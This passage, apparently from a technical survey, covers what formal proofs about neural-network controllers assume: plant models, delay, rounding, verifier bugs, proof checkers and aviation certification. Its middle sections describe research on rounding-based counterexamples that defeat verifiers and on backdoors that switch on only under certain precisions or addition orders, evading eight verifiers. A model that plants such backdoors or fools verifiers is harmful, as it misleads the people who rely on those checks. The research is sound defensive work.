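- The 99.5 per cent is the smallest safe share that the method claims within each region.
- The 99.9 per cent is the confidence that the random samples were not misleading. It describes the sampling procedure, not the aircraft.

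Together they imply, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that at least 97.0 per cent of the volume satisfies the property. A direct estimate from a million random points was 99.25 per cent, but it does not show which regions are safe. Neither figure is the probability of a safe flight, because the property concerns a single output and the inputs in real encounters are not evenly distributed.

A tile graph can't use these regions as proved tiles, because up to 0.5 per cent of a region may violate the property, and a single violating state on a trajectory can break the guarantee. Marzari and colleagues see the map as a guide to where the network needs retraining. A designer can also use it to decide where to run a sound verifier.

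## What the proof assumes about the real system

When a sound verifier proves every tile, the result holds for the equations that model the system. It holds for the real machine only if the machine moves according to those equations, acts on time and computes the network's output as the proof assumes.

### Plant equations that differ from the machine

The taxiing equations fix the aircraft's speed at 5 metres per second. At 6 metres per second, the aircraft drifts sideways 20 per cent faster than the proof allows for at the same heading error. The usual repair is to add a disturbance to the model:

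x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) + w, for any w in a set W.

If W contains every possible difference between the predicted and the actual next state, the proof covers the machine, but the guarantee is looser, as the scalar vehicle shows. Suppose its actuator delivers between 80 and 120 per cent of the commanded velocity, and the network stays within 0.2 of the reference u = −2x. Within |x| ≤ 1, the command is at most 2.2 metres per second, so the actuator can shift the next position by up to 0.1 × 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.044 metres. The network's error adds 0.02 metres, and the accumulation formula gives a final band of 0.064/0.2 = 0.32 metres, compared with 0.1 metres for a perfect actuator.

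Most of that increase comes from using the same disturbance limit everywhere, although the actuator's error is large only where the command is large, far from the centre line. A limit that varies with the state gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.84|x| + 0.024, which shrinks the band to 0.15 metres. The true band is still 0.1 metres, because the command points towards the line wherever |x| is above 0.1, and the actuator only changes how quickly the vehicle gets there.

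Engineers usually have to estimate W from measurements, and the largest difference they record is not a proven limit. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues borrow the idea of a disturbance from conformant synthesis, which widens an ideal model until it covers a real system's behaviour. In their taxi study, however, the disturbance covers only the network's departure from a linear model, so the proof does not account for any difference between the equations and a real Cessna.

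### Motion between steps, delay and jitter

A discrete-time proof covers only the instants at which the controller acts. If the state moves at a speed of at most s and the controller acts every T seconds, the state is always within sT/2 of where it is at the nearest of those instants. Enlarging the unsafe region by that distance makes the proof cover the motion in between. For two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second, with a controller that acts once per second, the margin is 1,200 feet, more than twice the 500-foot collision radius. Enclosing the continuous motion with a reachability tool gives a smaller margin but takes more computation.

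Delay can make a correct controller unstable. Suppose the vehicle's network copies the reference exactly, but each command uses the position from d steps earlier:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.2xₖ₋d.

This loop converges for delays of up to seven steps. At eight steps (0.8 seconds), the vehicle swings from side to side with growing amplitude, even though the network has zero error on every tile.

The analyst can treat a short delay as an extra action error. In 0.1 seconds the vehicle moves at most 0.22 metres, so the reference action for the old position differs from the one for the current position by at most 0.44. Adding the network's own error of 0.2 gives a total of 0.64, so the final band is 0.1 × 0.64/0.2 = 0.32 metres. For longer delays, the analyst can add past measurements to the state, which multiplies the number of tiles. Julian and Kochenderfer did the equivalent by tracking the last three advisories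 to model a slow pilot.

Jitter is variation in the time between actions. If the vehicle's interval varies between 0.08 and 0.12 seconds, its equation is the same as with the imprecise actuator, so the true band is again 0.1 metres. In a tile graph, the analyst links each tile to every tile that the plant could reach from it for any interval in the range. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real controllers run neither continuously nor at a perfectly fixed rate, and leave varying rates to future work.

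### States and hazards outside the specification

A network can copy its reference perfectly inside the operating region and fail just beyond it. Consider

π(x) = −2x + 4relu(x − 1).

For |x| ≤ 1, the network matches the reference controller exactly. At x = 2 its command is zero, and beyond that point it drives the vehicle away from the line. An invariant set rules this out only for disturbances within W. A stronger gust or a start outside the set can still put the vehicle beyond x = 2. A monitor can then switch to a fallback controller, provided the fallback is safe from that state.

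A specification can also omit a hazard. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the aim of making a system behave "as desired" is ambiguous, so they make it precise with temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". In their example, a robot must keep returning to two offices, never enter a conference room while it is occupied, and eventually visit a break room. The robot could stop in front of a fire exit between visits and still meet all these requirements. Similarly, the proof that the taxiing aircraft stays on the runway doesn't cover a collision with another aircraft on that runway.

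A verifier checks only the formula it receives, so it can't detect a missing requirement, and nothing in the model limits the harm that omission could cause. Engineers have to look for missing requirements by other means, such as hazard analysis, incident reports and simulations that they judge by criteria outside the specification.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The answer is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters. In 64-bit arithmetic with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

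For an ordinary controller, the effect is usually tiny. When a neuron adds n products, the rounding error is at most about

n × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the products' absolute values)

in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order of addition. With 50 inputs and products whose absolute values add up to 100, this is 0.0003. An error of that size in the vehicle's command would widen its final band by 0.15 millimetres. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the same formula allows an error of about 6, because the terms are huge and nearly cancel.

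A small error matters more when the network chooses between advisories, because it can change which of two nearly equal scores wins. A tile check can guard against this by requiring the winning score to lead by more than the rounding errors in the two scores combined.

Rounding can also break a property that obviously holds in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. The exact function never decreases as x grows, but its 32-bit version gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input.

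#### Counterexamples to verified claims

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs on which rounding makes a verified claim false. They used image classifiers and the complete verifier MIPVerify, and the claim was that no small change to an image's pixels alters its classification. The search had three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just accepts the claim.
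2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the classification.
3. Make further random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until the deployed network misclassifies the image.

Tests of 64 images on five mathematically equivalent implementations of the same network produced counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the fastest and least accurate method of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

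CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, proved the claim for 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits in the test but for none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left a margin that happened to be larger than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard built a network to defeat CROWN. The network compares two scores. The first comes from a ReLU neuron with the largest bias that, in exact arithmetic, keeps it off for every permitted input. The second is always 0.0000001.

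CROWN proves that the first score is always zero, so the second is always higher. But CROWN merges several layers into one set of weights, which rounds differently from the layer-by-layer calculation in the deployed network, where rounding can switch the neuron on and lift the first score above the second. Jia and Rinard found inputs that did this in all five implementations. They also show that an extra layer can scale the scores up to ordinary-looking values.

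#### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Szász and colleagues built backdoors into neural networks that switch on in some computing environments and not in others. Added neurons trigger the backdoor by computing sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition. A digit classifier with such a backdoor was right 98.11 per cent of the time in one precision and 0.11 per cent in the other. With one of the order-based backdoors, the classifier's accuracy on a graphics processor was 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

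Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. None reliably detected the precision backdoor or the hardest of the three order-based backdoors, although that order-based backdoor did not trigger in any of the eight environments they tried. They conclude that a verifier that is sound for a network as defined mathematically can be unsound for the network as deployed.

These networks were designed as attacks, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights that cancel so exactly. The results matter more to a buyer who accepts a supplier's network because it passed a verifier. They also show that a margin chosen by intuition cannot replace a proven bound on rounding error.

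#### Repairs

One solution is to keep the deployment environment fixed. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives sound bounds if it follows the deployed network's exact precision, rounding rule and order of operations. This can be done for a small controller on a single processor. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the analysis must cover every possible order.

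Jia and Rinard suggest another option, which is to make every activation a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. The exact result of a weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed result is off by less than half of s₀s₁, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/256, s₀s₁ is about 0.000015, so rounding removes any error below 0.0000076.

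The proof must apply to the quantised network, because quantising changes the weights and therefore the function the network computes. A designer who quantises a network after verifying it can either repeat the proof or bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, as ReluDiff does, and add that bound to each tile's error bound.

A verifier can also analyse the controller's program code directly, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 3 per cent, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues also found that the tools have improved over the years, but they can't yet replace network verifiers.

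### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program, and a wrong "safe" verdict looks the same as a right one. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested for such errors by planting counterexamples in the networks to be verified. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to classify the surrounding inputs correctly. They kept only the counterexamples that strong search methods failed to find, which left 206 across 26 networks.

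The test exposed wrong proofs from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of the verifier Marabou. The errors in the first two came from a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds on the assumption that the averaging windows in an image network never overlap. When the windows did overlap, the bounds were invalid and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two tools shared this code, their agreement on the false claims was not independent evidence. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

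No verifier returned a false result on the plain fully connected ReLU networks, the type most common in small state-based controllers. This is reassuring, but the test included only four such networks.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A refutation is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample, but checking a proof of safety takes more. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that also writes out its reasoning, and proposes that users trust only the small program that checks that reasoning.

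The proof is a tree. Each branch splits the problem into cases, and each leaf contains a list of multipliers that turn the constraints into a contradiction. For the earlier network f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), suppose the claim is that f stays below 1.1 on the tile −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. A counterexample would need f ≥ 1.1. The tree splits at x = 0:

- If x ≤ 0, then f = x + 1. Adding the constraints f − x ≤ 1, x ≤ 0 and −f ≤ −1.1 gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false.
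- If x ≥ 0, then f = (x + 1) − x = 1. Adding f ≤ 1 and −f ≤ −1.1 gives the same contradiction.

Every multiplier here is 1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding the cases and the multipliers may take the verifier hours, but the checker only has to do the additions and confirm that the cases cover everything. Larger proofs also contain lemmas that tighten the range of a neuron, which the checker also confirms. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making such proofs smaller.

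If rounding made the verifier wrongly report "safe", the check fails at one of the leaves and the user gets a warning. The check can also fail when the verdict is right but the written proof is flawed. In that case, another solver can supply a replacement proof for that leaf.

The checker still has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind the algorithm, including its use of the Farkas lemma. This removes most of the need to trust the verifier. However, the checked statement is still about a network that uses real numbers, which differs from the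 deployed network.

### What a certifier can use

Aviation authorities have not finished writing their rules for learned systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first consultation on AI in November 2025. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, which EASA presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) still describes the third issue of its AI concept paper as "proposed".

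EASA says it aims to maintain the current level of safety and allow AI into more areas of aviation. These aims neither require a formal proof nor rule one out.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly developing the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025. Its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the document as a process standard, meaning it covers how a company develops a product and seeks approval for it. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists 31 December 2026. Both dates are targets and don't show that the standard is in force.

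A small controller with fixed weights on a single processor always returns the same output for the same input. The same EUROCAE page's description of AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic therefore fits such a controller poorly. This matters for formal methods because Szász and colleagues consider a sound proof feasible on the condition that the arithmetic is repeatable.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also adapting existing safety principles to software that learns from data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists the main topics of the FAA's and EASA's work as model validation, data quality, transparency, human oversight, management over the product's life and monitoring in service. The list has no separate item for formal proof, but the article predicts that more advanced uses will depend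 on breakthroughs in verification methods.

It is unclear whether any approved aircraft system relies on a proof about a neural network. The collision-avoidance networks and the taxiing controller in these studies are research systems, and the accepted ACAS Xu standard that Damour and colleagues used as their requirement is a lookup table.

#### The case for the proofs

For a small controller that reads a few measured variables, a tile-by-tile proof is probably the strongest evidence available about the network itself. It covers every state in the operating region, including rare ones that millions of simulated encounters can miss. It also suits software certification, which, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics, requires developers to trace a system's behaviour to documented requirements. The individual weights of a trained network don't correspond to requirements, but each tile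 links a requirement to a proven limit on what the network does there.

Retraining changes the network's behaviour, which raises new certification questions. The network checks for VerticalCAS took only a few hours, so a company could repeat them for every new version.

#### The case against relying on them

Critics can reply that even if the proof settles doubts about the network, it leaves doubts about the model. If the plant equations are wrong, the delay is longer than assumed or the specification omits a hazard, the real system can still be unsafe even when every tile passes verification. A precise theorem may even make people less likely to question its assumptions.

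This objection is more serious for some models than for others. For the braking car, the uncertainty is in a few quantities, such as how hard the brakes can slow the car on a wet road and how long the controller takes to respond. Engineers can measure these quantities and add a margin, which they can't do for the behaviour of an unverified network at untested states. For a camera-based controller, the model includes an image generator, and no comparable set of measurements shows that the generator covers every image the camera could record.
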